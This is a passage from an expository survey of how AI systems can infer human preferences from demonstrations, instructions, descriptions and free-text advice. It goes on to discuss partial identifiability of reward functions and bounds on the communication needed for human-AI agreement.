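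A belief of 0.4 is too low to change what the AI builds. After the human puts a block at the side, another block at the side has an expected reward of 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, while a block on top has 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, so the AI puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the human puts her own block on top, R1 becomes certain that she wants the tall shape and adds a block at the side, completing the same shape. She gets the wrong shape either way. This happens whenever b is below 1/3, the prior at which the ceiling equals 0.5.

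### How the pragmatic AI gets past it

When the goal is the tall shape, the choice of which block to place first matters to H2 but not to H0. If H2 puts her block on top, R1 will be certain that she wants the tall shape. If she puts it at the side, R1 will be only 60 per cent sure, and because its choices are noisy, it may well add another block at the side.

With b = 0.25 and R1's rationality constant set to 1, R1 completes the tall shape 88 per cent of the time after a block on top, but only 60 per cent after a block at the side. If H2 wants the tall shape, she puts her block on top, where the expected reward is 1.76 compared with 1.20 at the side. If she wants the wide shape, she puts it at the side, where the expected reward is 0.80 compared with −0.24 on top. Because each goal now leads to a different action, R3 infers from a block at the side that she wants the wide shape and completes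 it. If H2 is perfectly rational, R3's belief in the wide shape reaches 1.

R3 can learn from her choice without assuming that she is perfect. If it assumes that she makes a Boltzmann choice with β = 2, its belief in the wide shape rises to 0.55, which is already enough to change its reply. With β = 5, that belief rises to 0.86.

This argument oddly depends on R1 making mistakes. If R1 always gave its best reply, it would build the tall shape after either action, and H2 would have no reason to prefer either. When b is below 1/3, making R1 more reliable shrinks the difference between H2's options exponentially, so she has to be increasingly rational to act on it. It is hard to believe that people make such a calculation. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac compare the resulting code to a focal point, an option that people settle on because it stands out, such as noon as a time to meet. This comparison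 is more plausible, since a block at the side is a natural way to ask for a shape that needs only blocks at the side.

They plotted the AI's belief for a range of priors and assumed levels of human rationality. As the assumed rationality increased, the literal AI's belief levelled off at the ceiling, while the pragmatic AI's approached certainty, even from a prior of 0.01. They call the pragmatic AI *corrigible* because the human can steer it to either shape, whatever it believed at first. They calculated these results from the model, without human participants.

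### When one step is enough

Two conditions guarantee that R3 and H2 will do as well as possible after a single exchange. First, every goal must have its own signal, meaning that no action is optimal for H2 under two different goals. Second, signalling must not reduce the reward, so that the human and the AI can still earn as much as if the AI had known the goal from the start. The two policies then form an optimal equilibrium, because no pair of policies can earn more than that.

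The block task meets both conditions. Placing two blocks at the side earns the maximum of 2 for the wide shape, and placing one on top and then one at the side earns 2 for the tall shape. The game with paperclips and staples meets neither condition, because the human had only three possible actions for a continuous range of preferences and sometimes gave up a little of her own reward to send the better signal.

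A program can check the conditions quickly, in time proportional to the number of goals multiplied by the number of actions each player has. If they fail, the method gives no answer. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave to future work the cases in which one action is best for several goals. Those cases are probably common outside small examples, since people usually have many more possible preferences than convenient ways to signal them.

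### What if the human is not teaching?

The pragmatic AI assumes that the human is teaching. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked what happens when this assumption is wrong, and whether that is worse than the opposite mistake of interpreting a teacher literally.

In one example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass. It watches a human take the pavement. If grass is allowed, a human who isn't teaching is equally likely to take either route, while a teacher would walk on the grass to show that it is fine. Starting from even odds, the literal robot, which assumes the human isn't teaching, raises its belief that grass is forbidden to 2/3. This is the same formula as the inference ceiling, with b = 0.5. The pragmatic robot, which assumes she is teaching, becomes certain that grass is forbidden. If she wasn't teaching,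 the evidence supports a belief of only 2/3, so the literal robot has the right amount of doubt. If she was, that doubt keeps it from learning all it could.

Milli and Dragan then prove a general ranking for games in which both players receive the same reward. From best to worst, allowing for ties, the pairs are:

1. A pedagogic human and a pragmatic AI.
2. A pedagogic human and a literal AI.
3. A human who is not teaching and a literal AI.
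4. A human who is not teaching and a pragmatic AI.

The proof has three steps. A pragmatic AI is by definition the best reply to a pedagogic human, so it does at least as well with her as a literal AI does. With a literal AI, a pedagogic human does at least as well as a human who isn't teaching, because a pedagogic human is defined as one who improves on that human's behaviour. A literal AI is the best reply to a human who isn't teaching, so it does at least as well with that human as a pragmatic AI does. Therefore, a literal AI with a pedagogic human never does worse than a pragmatic AI with a human who isn't teaching.

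The block task follows this ranking. With b = 0.25 and perfectly rational players, the average rewards are:

| | Literal AI | Pragmatic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human who acts as if alone | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Pedagogic human | 1.5 | 2 |

The pragmatic AI loses reward with the first human because she starts at the side half the time even when she wants the tall shape, and the AI takes this as a request for the wide shape.

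The theorem only compares two mistakes, so it doesn't prove that an AI should always read actions literally. The better choice depends on what share of people teach. In the block task, the pragmatic AI does better on average if more than a third of people teach.

### The test on real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan tested both readings on the coloured-tile paths that Ho and colleagues had recorded. The AI had to pick the true reward function out of eight. The pragmatic AI used a model of teaching from *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2018), with the settings that had best matched people's behaviour.

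As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic AI did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal AI did with people who were. But the pragmatic AI was also slightly less accurate than the literal one when people were teaching, which the theorem does not predict. That difference was not statistically significant, so it is safer to conclude that the pragmatic reading showed no benefit with the people it was designed for.

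When a computer generated the demonstrations from the teaching model, the pragmatic AI did better, as expected. Real teachers therefore didn't behave like the model. The teaching model better described only 70.0 per cent of the people in the teaching group, while the literal model better described 89.7 per cent of the other group. Simulating a population in which only 70 per cent teach lowered the pragmatic AI's accuracy to 90 per cent and hardly affected the literal AI, but the pragmatic AI was still more accurate. Milli and Dragan conclude that people must also depart from the model in other ways, which they could not identify.

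Giving the pragmatic AI a more accurate model of people did not fix this. A model that mixes teaching with ordinary behaviour predicted people's moves much better but did not improve the AI's inferences. The paper also shows that a model can be better at predicting actions and worse at inferring preferences. In its example, the first model makes the observed actions four times as likely as the second does, but gives the true preferences a joint probability of 0.125, compared with 0.148 under the second. The second model underestimates how often people take an action that only one preference would produce. This makes its predictions less accurate but does not affect its inferences, because the action reveals the preference however rare the model takes it to be.

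### The case for control

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic AI responds more to what the human does, which gives her more control over the outcome even if its model of her is inaccurate.

In the block task, they are right about control. With the pragmatic AI, a block at the side always produces the wide shape and a block on top always produces the tall one. With the literal AI and a prior below 1/3, nothing the human does will produce the wide shape. A human who learns how the pragmatic AI responds can get either shape, even if she has never thought about what it believes.

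This doesn't answer the objection about people who have not yet discovered it, and they can lose a lot of reward. Suppose that only 1 per cent of people want the wide shape and the AI knows this. If nobody teaches, the literal AI earns 1.98 on average and the pragmatic AI only 1.01, because it misreads half of the people who want the tall shape. If everyone teaches, the pragmatic AI earns 2, only 0.02 more than the literal one. The pragmatic AI therefore earns more on average only if at least about 98 per cent of people teach.

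The argument for control is much stronger when the AI's prior is wrong. If a faulty assumption makes the AI 99 per cent sure of the tall shape when many people want the wide one, a literal AI will keep building the wrong shape, and nobody can correct it with a block. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also argue that pragmatic reading reduces the overconfidence of literal AIs. That is true here, but in the grass example the pragmatic robot is the overconfident one.

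The evidence against pragmatic AIs has limits too. Participants in Ho and colleagues' experiment believed they were teaching another person, and they got no feedback on what their pupil had learned. Someone who uses the same AI every day sees how it responds and can adjust. Neither side has tested whether this teaches people how a pragmatic AI interprets their actions, although the argument for control depends on it.

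An AI could also avoid committing to either reading. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer How End-Users Teach and Learn Through Human-Robot Interaction*, criticise robots that assume everyone interacts in the same way, and propose that the robot infer how each user teaches. If the AI in the block task thinks that half of all people teach, a block at the side raises its belief in the wide shape from 0.25 to 0.57, enough for the AI to build it. There is some evidence that behaviour reveals who is teaching. In *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues found that a simulated observer who was unsure whether people were teaching judged the teachers' paths to be more deliberately informative than the others. But Milli and Dragan tried a mixed model, which was a step in the same direction, and it brought no improvement. They suggest instead building AIs simple enough for people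 to learn how to teach them.

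## Telling the AI in words: instructions and descriptions

A person who can place only one block can only hope that the AI interprets her move as she meant it. If they share a language, she can say "I want the wide shape". They don't have to settle on a code first, as the players in the paperclip game did, because the words already have agreed meanings.

Ordinary speech still leaves a lot out. A traveller who asks for "the JetBlue flight" hasn't said why she wants it or whether she would want the same airline next month. An AI that uses only the literal meaning of her request will book the right flight today but have almost no basis for choosing her next one.

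### From literal to intended meaning

The standard mathematical model of how listeners fill such gaps is the *Rational Speech Acts* framework, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with an example in which Alice tells Bob that she ate some of the cookies. Bob infers that she didn't eat all of them, although her sentence would also be true if she had.

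To put numbers on this, suppose that there were three cookies, that Bob thinks Alice is equally likely to have eaten one, two or three, and that she can say either "some" or "all". The model has three steps:

1. A literal listener rules out whatever the sentence contradicts. "Some" is true of one, two or three cookies, so each keeps a probability of 1/3. "All" leaves only three.
2. A speaker makes a Boltzmann choice among the sentences, valuing each by the logarithm of the probability that the literal listener would then give to the truth. With β = 1, she picks true sentences in proportion to that probability. If she ate all three cookies, "all" would give the truth a probability of 1 and "some" only 1/3, so she would say "some" a quarter of the time. If she ate one or two, "some" is her only true option.
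3. A pragmatic listener applies Bayes' rule to this model of the speaker. After "some", the probability that she ate all three is (1/4) / (1 + 1 + 1/4) = 1/9.

Bob's belief that Alice ate everything therefore falls from 1/3 to 1/9. If he assumes β = 3, it falls below 2 per cent.

The pragmatic AI in the block task reasoned in the same way about a human who anticipated a literal AI. A literal listener can interpret words using a dictionary, but the literal AI had to interpret each action using a model of someone working alone.

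### Speaking for the sake of later reward

In the cookie example, Alice wants Bob to have true beliefs. In Sumers and colleagues' work, the speaker instead aims to maximise the reward the listener earns after hearing her. Their example is a guide advising someone who is about to pick mushrooms.

Each mushroom has one of three colours and one of three patterns, and its reward is the sum of its colour's value and its pattern's value. Green is worth +2, red 0 and blue −2. Spotted is worth +1, solid 0 and striped −1. A spotted green mushroom is therefore worth +3 and a striped blue one −3. The reward parameter θ is the list of these six values, which the guide knows and the listener does not. A patch contains three of the nine kinds of mushroom, so there are 84 possible patches.

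The guide sees the first patch and sends one message, which can be of two types:

- An *instruction* names one of the nine kinds of mushroom. A literal listener takes that kind whenever it is there and otherwise picks at random.
- A *description* gives the value of one feature, such as "blue is −2". With six features and five possible values from −2 to +2, there are 30 descriptions. A literal listener believes the description, assumes nothing about the other features and makes a Boltzmann choice with β = 3.

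The listener then visits H patches, of which the guide has seen only the first. Sumers and colleagues call H the *horizon* and use it to measure the AI's autonomy. At H = 1 the guide is supervising the only choice the listener will make, while at H = 10 the listener will make nine choices without her. The value of a message u to the guide is

U(u) = (1/H)·U_present(u) + (1 − 1/H)·U_future(u)

where U_present is the expected reward in the patch she can see and U_future is the average over all 84 patches.

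Take a first patch with a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a solid red one (0) and a solid blue one (−2). The formula gives these values for three possible messages:

| Message | H = 1 | H = 2 | H = 3 | H = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| "Blue is −2" | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| "Green is +2" | −0.33 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.87 |

If the listener will visit only this patch, the instruction is best because it guarantees the best mushroom. But only a third of all patches contain a spotted red mushroom, and in the others the listener has to guess. The warning about blue gives up some reward now, since the listener can't tell the two red mushrooms apart, but it is useful in most later patches. By H = 4, the best of the three messages is the one about green, even though the guide's current patch contains nothing green. The simulated speaker of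 Sumers and colleagues changed messages in the same order, from the spotted red mushroom to blue and then to green.

A simulated guide limited to instructions earned an average of 1.75 across all 84 starting patches at H = 1, the maximum possible. Descriptions did nearly as well, because a single feature is often enough to pick out the best of only three mushrooms. In larger patches it often isn't, so the advantage of instructions grows. Descriptions generalised much better than instructions as the horizon lengthened. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), a shorter paper that relies on simulation, reports that a guide who could use both types of message gave only descriptions once H was above 2.

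An instruction like "take the 6 p.m. flight" works well if a traveller will check every booking her assistant makes. If she wants it to book a year of trips unsupervised, she should tell it her preferences, such as what she thinks of layovers.

The speaker's aim doesn't require her to tell the truth, so the model can favor a false message over a true one. In the patch above with H = 2, the false message "spotted is +2" is worth 0.81, more than any message in the table, while the true message "spotted is +1" is worth 0.69. The literal listener chooses noisily, so exaggerating the value makes the listener pick spotted mushrooms more reliably.

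### Misjudging how far a message reaches

A pragmatic listener infers from the message the values that would have led the guide to choose it. If the guide says "take the spotted red one" in the same patch, a pragmatic listener can infer that spots are probably worth more than a solid pattern, since otherwise the guide would have had no reason to prefer that red mushroom to the other. A literal listener learns nothing about other patches from this instruction.

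How much more it should infer depends on the guide's horizon. If she was thinking only of this patch, the instruction is evidence that the spotted red mushroom is the best of three. If she was thinking of ten patches, she is unlikely to have used her only message on spotted red mushrooms unless they were worth picking nearly everywhere. In simulations where the guide cared only about the first patch, Sumers and colleagues found that a pragmatic listener assuming a longer horizon generalised too far and earned less than a literal one. Milli and Dragan's objection to pragmatic AIs applies here too, because the listener's model of the human is wrong.

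The repair is to treat the horizon as unknown and infer it together with the reward parameter:

P(θ | u, s) ∝ Σ_H P(u | θ, s, H) · P(H) · P(θ)

Here, s is the patch the guide can see and u is her message. The listener considers several horizons (1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 in the simulations, all equally likely at first), works out how probable the message would be under each, and adds up the results. Guides with a short horizon tend to give instructions, so an instruction makes a short horizon more likely and the listener generalises less. A description suggests a longer horizon, so the listener applies it more widely. In the simulations, this listener drew more cautious conclusions but avoided the losses from assuming the wrong horizon.

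### What people chose to say

To test the model with people, Sumers and colleagues then recruited 119 participants to act as guides for tourists and kept the 99 who passed comprehension and attention checks. Each guide advised 28 tourists, choosing the most helpful message from drop-down menus. The menus offered nine instructions and 16 descriptions, because the experimenters had removed the worthless features and the value 0. The guide saw the tourist's first patch and knew whether the tourist would then visit zero, one or three unknown patches. Guides never found out what the tourists picked.

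More than nine in ten used both types of message. As the model predicts, they favoured instructions when the tourist had only one patch to visit and descriptions when there were more.

The experimenters gave each of the 2,772 messages to several simulated listeners and measured the average reward each would earn across all 84 patches. A listener that picks at random earns 0, and one that knows every value earns 1.75. The experimenters also let each listener keep learning from its own picks and measured how much less reward it earned over 25 picks than it would have by always taking the best mushroom.

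| How the listener interprets the message | Average reward per patch | Reward lost over 25 picks |
|---|---|---|
| No message | – | 12.14 |
| Literally | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatically, assuming H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatically, assuming H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatically, knowing the true H | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatically, inferring H | 0.94 | 9.55 |

A listener that interpreted a single message pragmatically earned more than half of the maximum reward. The listener that inferred the horizon earned slightly more on average than the one that knew it, probably because people didn't follow the theory exactly. Some guides gave a tourist with three more patches the kind of message the model predicts for a tourist with none, and a listener that infers the horizon from the message can allow for that.

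The results slightly overstate how well the pragmatic listeners do, because Sumers and colleagues chose the guide's rationality constant to maximise reward on these same messages. But the choice mattered little, since the listener that inferred the horizon earned at least 0.85 with any constant from 1 to 10, still more than the literal listener.

Almost all of the benefit of pragmatic interpretation came from instructions. It raised the average reward by 0.42 after an instruction and lowered it by 0.07 after a description. The loss occurred because the pragmatic listener's model of guides gave no weight to truth, and so predicted that they would exaggerate. Real guides almost always gave true descriptions, even when exaggerating would have earned more. When a guide said that spotted was worth +1, the model still treated +2 as quite plausible. With these guides, interpreting descriptions literally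 would have earned more reward.

Literal obedience also had a drawback once the listener could learn from experience. Of the instructions, 57 per cent named a mushroom that was not the best of the nine kinds, usually because the best kind wasn't in the patch. A literal listener kept taking the named mushroom whenever it appeared, even after it had learned from its own picks that another was probably worth more.

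### The choice and the reason for it

In the flight-booking game of Lin and colleagues, people could type whatever they liked, whereas the guides could only pick from a menu. One player, the user, saw a list of eight weights and three flights, and described the flight she wanted. In each later round, both players saw three new flights, and the assistant could either choose one for her or ask for another message. Both players lost points if the assistant chose wrong, and a right choice earned more if it hadn't asked for help. The user therefore had a reason to send messages that would still be useful in later rounds.

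The players sent 2,568 messages in 813 games. Some messages only identified a flight, such as "i like the flight that is $64". Others described preferences that apply to any set of flights, such as "anything but american". Many did both. For example, a player who asks for "one stop that is short" picks out a flight and also reveals something about her general preferences.

Lin and colleagues treat each message u as a mixture of these two purposes:

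P(u | θ, flights) = α·P_action(u | θ, flights) + (1 − α)·P_reward(u | θ)

The first term is the probability that the user would say this to get the right flight out of the three, and the second is the probability that she would say it to describe her preferences. At α = 1 she cares only about the current booking, much like a guide with H = 1. They set α to 0.5 and compared three ways of inferring the weights. They scored each one by generating 1,000 new sets of three flights and counting how often the inferred and true weights ranked the same flight highest.

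| Evidence used | Right flight in new sets |
|---|---|
| Only the flight the message refers to | 52.8% |
| Only the wording of the message | 57.8% |
| Both | 59.1% |

Random guessing would be right a third of the time, and a program that knew three of the eight weights exactly would be right 60.2 per cent of the time. Most of the improvement over the first method comes from the wording. The traveller who wanted the expensive JetBlue flight called it "the JetBlue flight" when she could have called it "the expensive flight", which suggests the airline mattered to her.

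The wording helped most early on, after the first few messages, because people tend to mention the features they feel strongly about. They then kept mentioning the same features, while each new flight they chose still gave evidence about the others. Both kinds of evidence are therefore worth keeping when an assistant works with the same user for a long time.

The mixture can't resolve every ambiguity. If a user says she likes the cheap JetBlue flight, she may like JetBlue, or she may mention it only to distinguish that flight from the other two. A program that always chose the right interpretation would have reached 62.9 per cent. Ordinary users may also be harder to understand, because Lin and colleagues assigned the players' preferences and tested on the 91 games with the highest scores, in which the players had communicated unusually well.

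### Advice in free text

All these models need a probability for every message the speaker might have sent. A program can list the messages when there are only 25 or 39. Lin and colleagues used a fixed set of short messages from their training data. For open-ended language, a program can use a language model to estimate how likely a person would be to write a given sentence.

Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, did this for ten simple video games. Players saw only coloured squares and had to find out which ones were deadly, which were useful and how to win. The program considered many possible sets of rules T and updated its belief using its own experience E and a previous player's written advice L:

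P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) · P(L | T) · P(T)

To estimate P(L | T), the program described the rules T to a language model, LLaMA-3.1-70B, asked it for advice to a future player, and calculated the probability that the model would produce exactly the words in L. Advice to avoid yellow is more probable if yellow kills the player, so this advice raises the program's belief in rules that make yellow deadly. The rules include what earns points and what wins the game, so the program learns the reward function along with the rest of the rules.

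The 120 human participants either played without help or received advice from a previous human player or from the program. With human advice, the median number of attempts fell from 4 to 2.25 for people and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the program. Messages that described in detail how to win were among the most useful. In four of the games, players warned about dangers died 37 to 67 per cent less often. Advice helped people least in games that depend on quick reactions.

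About 11 per cent of the messages contained mistakes, which could mislead both people and the program. In one game, a person and the program read a false warning about green blocks, which were harmless. Neither touched the blocks in the first three episodes, while other players touched them five times on average. A learner who believes such advice will avoid the one experience that could correct it. This is a serious problem if the advice is about a user's preferences. An assistant that wrongly concludes that a traveller hates layovers may never show her a flight with one, so she gets no chance to choose it.

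The program learned more from advice written by another copy of itself than from human advice, even when both kinds of advice were based on the same human games. It mostly could not use the analogies, general strategies and remarks about the player's feelings in human messages, although other people could.

### Do language models already do this?

Colas and colleagues also had LLaMA-3.1-70B play the games directly, without the Bayesian program around it. It solved the first level in only three of the ten games and did not learn significantly better with advice. The model is from 2024, and the games test planning as much as language, so the result is weak evidence about whether a current model would understand the advice.

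*On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) tests understanding more directly, using a party game. A speaker sees a secret number on a scale between two concepts, such as 70 on a scale from hot (0) to cold (100), and gives a short clue. The listener then guesses the number. For the clue "early winter", human listeners guessed 76 on average. The study collected 40 human guesses for each of 100 clues and gave the same clues to several language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

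The largest models guessed about as accurately as people, and adding an explicit Rational Speech Acts calculation did not significantly improve their guesses. Some models that reasoned in writing before answering were already comparing the clue with others the speaker could have given. The calculation helped more when a model gave the clues. With clues from the open model Qwen3 32B, human listeners missed the target by 15.5 points on average. The error fell to 11.9 when the model first considered how a listener would interpret each of 32 candidate clues. With clues written by people, it was 9.0.

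The models' guesses were also more concentrated than the human listeners'. An assistant that is too sure of what a user meant will underestimate the value of asking her.

Smaller models have more trouble with implied meaning. Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *PRAGREST* that language models often fall back on the literal meaning of a sentence. They had models write their own practice questions and answer them by comparing what the speaker said with what she would have said if she had meant something else. They then trained the models to reason this way unprompted. Averaged over three tests, accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 5.5 for Qwen3-14B. On a test covering many kinds of implied meaning, the smaller model improved from 73.4 to 80.5 per cent. The same training without the comparison reached 77.5 per cent, so comparing alternatives, which is central to the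 Rational Speech Acts framework, accounted for part of the gain. The larger model came within one percentage point of estimated human performance on all three tests.

Large models therefore no longer seem to have major difficulty interpreting implied meaning. But neither study tested whether a model can infer a reward function from a request, or judge which other situations the request applies to. An assistant may understand which flight a user means by "the JetBlue one" and still wrongly record that she prefers JetBlue on every trip.

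### Treating the AI's own code as a message

Some alignment researchers want to extend this kind of interpretation to everything people give an AI. They propose a *communication prior*, an assumption built into the AI that people choose their messages in order to be understood. In its idealised form, the AI's belief in an intended meaning X after a message "M" is

P(X | "M") ∝ P("M" is the best message for X | X) · P₀(X | "M")

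where P₀ is the belief after taking the message literally, and the best message for X is the one that makes P(X | "M") highest. A written reward such as "lowest fare" would count as evidence in this way, much as it does in inverse reward design. The communication prior could also cover the AI's source code, so that an AI might notice that the program it is running isn't quite the one its programmers intended, and act on their intention instead. If the original code and its model of people were close enough to correct, it could repair the remaining errors itself.

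The formula doesn't determine a single answer. P(X | "M") appears on both sides, and many codes satisfy it as long as they respect the literal meanings and both parties use them. We can pick out one of these codes by starting from the literal interpretation and updating repeatedly. But people don't reliably reason through many such steps, so the AI needs a realistic model of how they choose their words.

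The strongest objection to the proposal is that the AI interprets every correction using its current model of people, so a bad enough model will also distort the messages meant to fix it. The pragmatic listener in the mushroom experiment had a mild form of this problem. It expected guides to exaggerate, so it doubted true statements, and a guide who insisted that the spotted feature was worth exactly +1 could not have convinced it. An AI that treats every part of its design as open to reinterpretation also has no fixed rule to fall back on. The proposal can correct small errors, but it relies on the programmers to get close enough at the start, and nobody has worked out how close that is.

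### Is language necessary?

In *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022), the philosopher Travis LaCroix makes the stronger claim that robust value alignment is impossible without linguistic communication. By "robust" he means that the AI's objectives are as close to the human's as the stakes require.

LaCroix's argument starts from the *principal-agent problem* in economics, in which a principal relies on an agent to act on her behalf. In the standard economic model, conflicting goals alone don't cause trouble, because a principal who knew everything the agent knew could write a contract that made the agent do what she wanted. Missing information can cause trouble even when both have the same goal. LaCroix gives the example of a principal who picks a number that the agent must guess for both to be paid. He takes alignment to have the same structure,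 and concludes that it is mainly a problem of transferring information and that more complex values need a richer means of transferring it. He argues that language is uniquely rich because people can combine a limited vocabulary into an unlimited number of sentences whose meanings depend on their parts, so sufficiently complex alignment requires language.

LaCroix considers the uniqueness of language perhaps the most contentious premise. One objection is that an AI could learn values from behaviour through inverse reinforcement learning. He replies that many reward functions fit the same behaviour and that behaviour is only a proxy for values. These are good reasons not to rely on behaviour alone, but they don't show that language is the only remedy. The Minecraft assistant, for instance, learned enough to be useful just by watching the player build.

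LaCroix's reply to another objection creates a bigger problem for his argument. The objection is that language would seem unnecessary if a future device could read a person's values directly from her brain. LaCroix answers that, on one influential theory, people think in a mental language whose parts combine as words do, so the device would still be using linguistic communication. But if any system with combinable parts counts as language, so does computer code, including a reward function written in it. That makes the claim that alignment needs language much weaker, because it then requires only a code rich enough to express complicated values and gives no reason to prefer ordinary speech to a formal specification.

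## How much must be communicated, and what cannot be

An AI can remain unsure which reward function a person has, even with a code rich enough to express any reward function. Suppose one traveller values the right flight at 1 and the wrong one at 0, while another values them at 6 and 5. The extra 5 multiplies the top and bottom of the Boltzmann choice formula by the same factor and cancels out. The two travellers therefore choose with identical probabilities, and the AI cannot tell them apart however many bookings it sees.

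*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) calls a reward function *partially identifiable* when several candidates fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data. The paper examines which candidates each kind of data leaves open, and when it matters which one the AI learns.

### Changes that leave behaviour alone

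Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the best behavior in a single choice or in a task that never ends. It can change the best behavior in a task that the AI can finish early. For instance, an extra point per step would reward a kitchen robot for taking longer to make coffee.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves the best action unchanged. It changes how often a Boltzmann chooser makes mistakes, but so does changing β, and her choices depend only on the product of β and the rewards. A traveller with β = 1 who values two flights at 2 and 0 behaves like one with β = 2 who values them at 1 and 0, so an AI that doesn't know β can't tell whether she cares a lot about which flight she gets or chooses carefully.

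*Potential shaping* is less obvious. It turns a reward function R₁ into another, R₂, by the rule

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here, action a takes the world from state s to state s′, γ is the discount factor, and Φ gives each state a number, which must be 0 wherever the task ends. Suppose a traveller passes through a hub airport, with γ = 0.9, Φ = 10 at the hub and Φ = 0 everywhere else. Landing at the hub adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 to her reward. Leaving subtracts 10, but one step later, so discounting reduces this to 9 and her total is unchanged. Anyone reading R₂ would think she loves arriving at the hub and hates leaving it, yet she would book the same trips under either function. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping never changes which policies are optimal, whatever the environment.

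### When the difference matters

In Skalse and colleagues' general test, a source of data is good enough for a purpose if any two reward functions that would produce the same data also give the same result for that purpose. Potential shaping and rescaling don't change which policy is best in the environment where the AI learned, so the data don't need to determine them if the purpose is to find that policy. The data do need to determine the scale if the AI has to weigh one person's reward against another's, for example when two travellers want the last seat.

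Another change they define, *S′-redistribution*, moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's expected reward. Suppose a traveller values catching a tight connection at 1 and missing it at −4, and one passenger in five misses it. Her expected reward is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0, the same as for a traveller who doesn't care either way, so both make the same choices about this connection. At an airport where only 5 per cent miss the connection, her expected reward is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.75, while the other traveller's is still 0. An AI that learned from their choices at the first airport can't tell which of them it is booking for at the second.

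Rewards for events that never happen during learning can take any value. The robot that trained on ground without lava has this problem.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers potential shaping and S′-redistribution together, combined in any order. If the AI knows β and sees a Boltzmann chooser make every possible choice many times, these are the only two ambiguities left. From the choice frequencies, the AI can work out how far each action falls short of the best one in the long run. Shaping any reward function that fits the choices, with Φ set to each state's value under the best policy, produces a function whose expected rewards are those shortfalls. Two functions that fit the same choices therefore have the same expected rewards after this shaping, so they can differ only by shaping and redistribution.

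A ranking shows which option a person prefers, but not how strongly. A traveller who needs to arrive early ranks the morning flight above the evening one whether or not she has a job interview to miss. But the interview can change which flight an unsure assistant should book. The assistant needs other evidence of the stakes, such as how rarely she picks the wrong flight when she has an interview, or a message telling it about the interview.

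Further processing can't recover information missing from the data. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an intermediate result is too ambiguous for some purpose, so is anything computed from it alone. Adding a second kind of data can help, because it may distinguish candidate reward models that the first kind could not.

### Counting messages

These results assume unlimited data. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) asks how many messages people and AIs must exchange before they agree.

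Take one human, one AI and one task. The task has D possible states, and a function f gives each state a score between 0 and 1, for instance how good a particular booking would be. Each party has its own prior over the states and some private information that rules out a few of them. They take turns announcing the score they currently expect. After each announcement, the listener works out in which states the speaker would have announced that number, rules out the others and updates its belief. They agree when

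P(|human's expected score − AI's expected score| ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, their expectations must be within 0.1 of each other more than 95 per cent of the time. They only have to agree on how good they expect the outcome to be, not on a reward function, and they could both be wrong.

If the two start from a common prior, D doesn't affect the number of messages they need. Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 that they need at most about 1/(δε²), which is 1,000 times some constant for ε = δ = 0.1. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), an earlier version of the same paper, uses this bound for comparison. Under a common prior, neither party can predict which way the next message will move its own expectation, so each exchange raises the average square of an expectation by roughly δε² while the two still have at least a δ chance of differing by more than ε. A score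 never exceeds 1, so this can happen only about 1/(δε²) times.

The argument breaks down when the priors differ, because one party can then expect a message to move the other in a particular direction. Nayebi adds an earlier stage in which the parties keep talking until they can construct a prior that fits what both of them now believe. As long as they disagree, every few messages let at least one of them distinguish between states that it previously couldn't. A party can divide D states into smaller groups at most D − 1 times, so this stage takes a number of messages proportional to D at most. For one human and one AI, the total is at most of order

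D + 1/(ε²δ²)

For M tasks and N parties, it is at most of order MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

These are upper limits, so fewer messages might be enough. Nayebi's lower limit for all possible methods is of order MN² log(1/ε) bits, which doesn't grow with the number of states, D. The lower limit that does grow with D applies only to a narrower class of methods, in which the parties first construct a common prior in a particular way and each bit changes the likelihood of a state by at most a fixed factor. These methods need at least about MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) bits in the worst case, where ν measures the distance between the priors.

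### Thirty yes-or-no features

Suppose a state consists of n features, each either present or absent, so that D = 2ⁿ. With 10 features there are 1,024 states, and with 30 there are more than a billion. For ε = δ = 0.1, the term 1/(ε²δ²) is 10,000, so D is the larger term when there are 14 or more features, and it doubles with each additional feature. The bounds leave out constant factors, so these figures show how the required communication grows and are not estimates for actual conversations.

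A person can answer 30 yes-or-no questions with 30 bits, and specifying one of the 390,625 sets of preferences in the flight-booking game of Lin and colleagues takes only 19. These messages can be short because the human knows the answer and both sides know the code. Nayebi's first stage could require a billion messages for 30 features because neither party need know the state, and their priors can differ in any way. One might think that people who like aisle seats usually hate layovers, while the other thinks the opposite, and so on for every combination of features. A prior over 30 features contains more than a billion separate probabilities, and the parties have to reconcile theirs by announcing one expected score at a time. The number of messages grows exponentially with the number of features because the parties lack a shared starting point, which an assistance game assumes the players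 already have.

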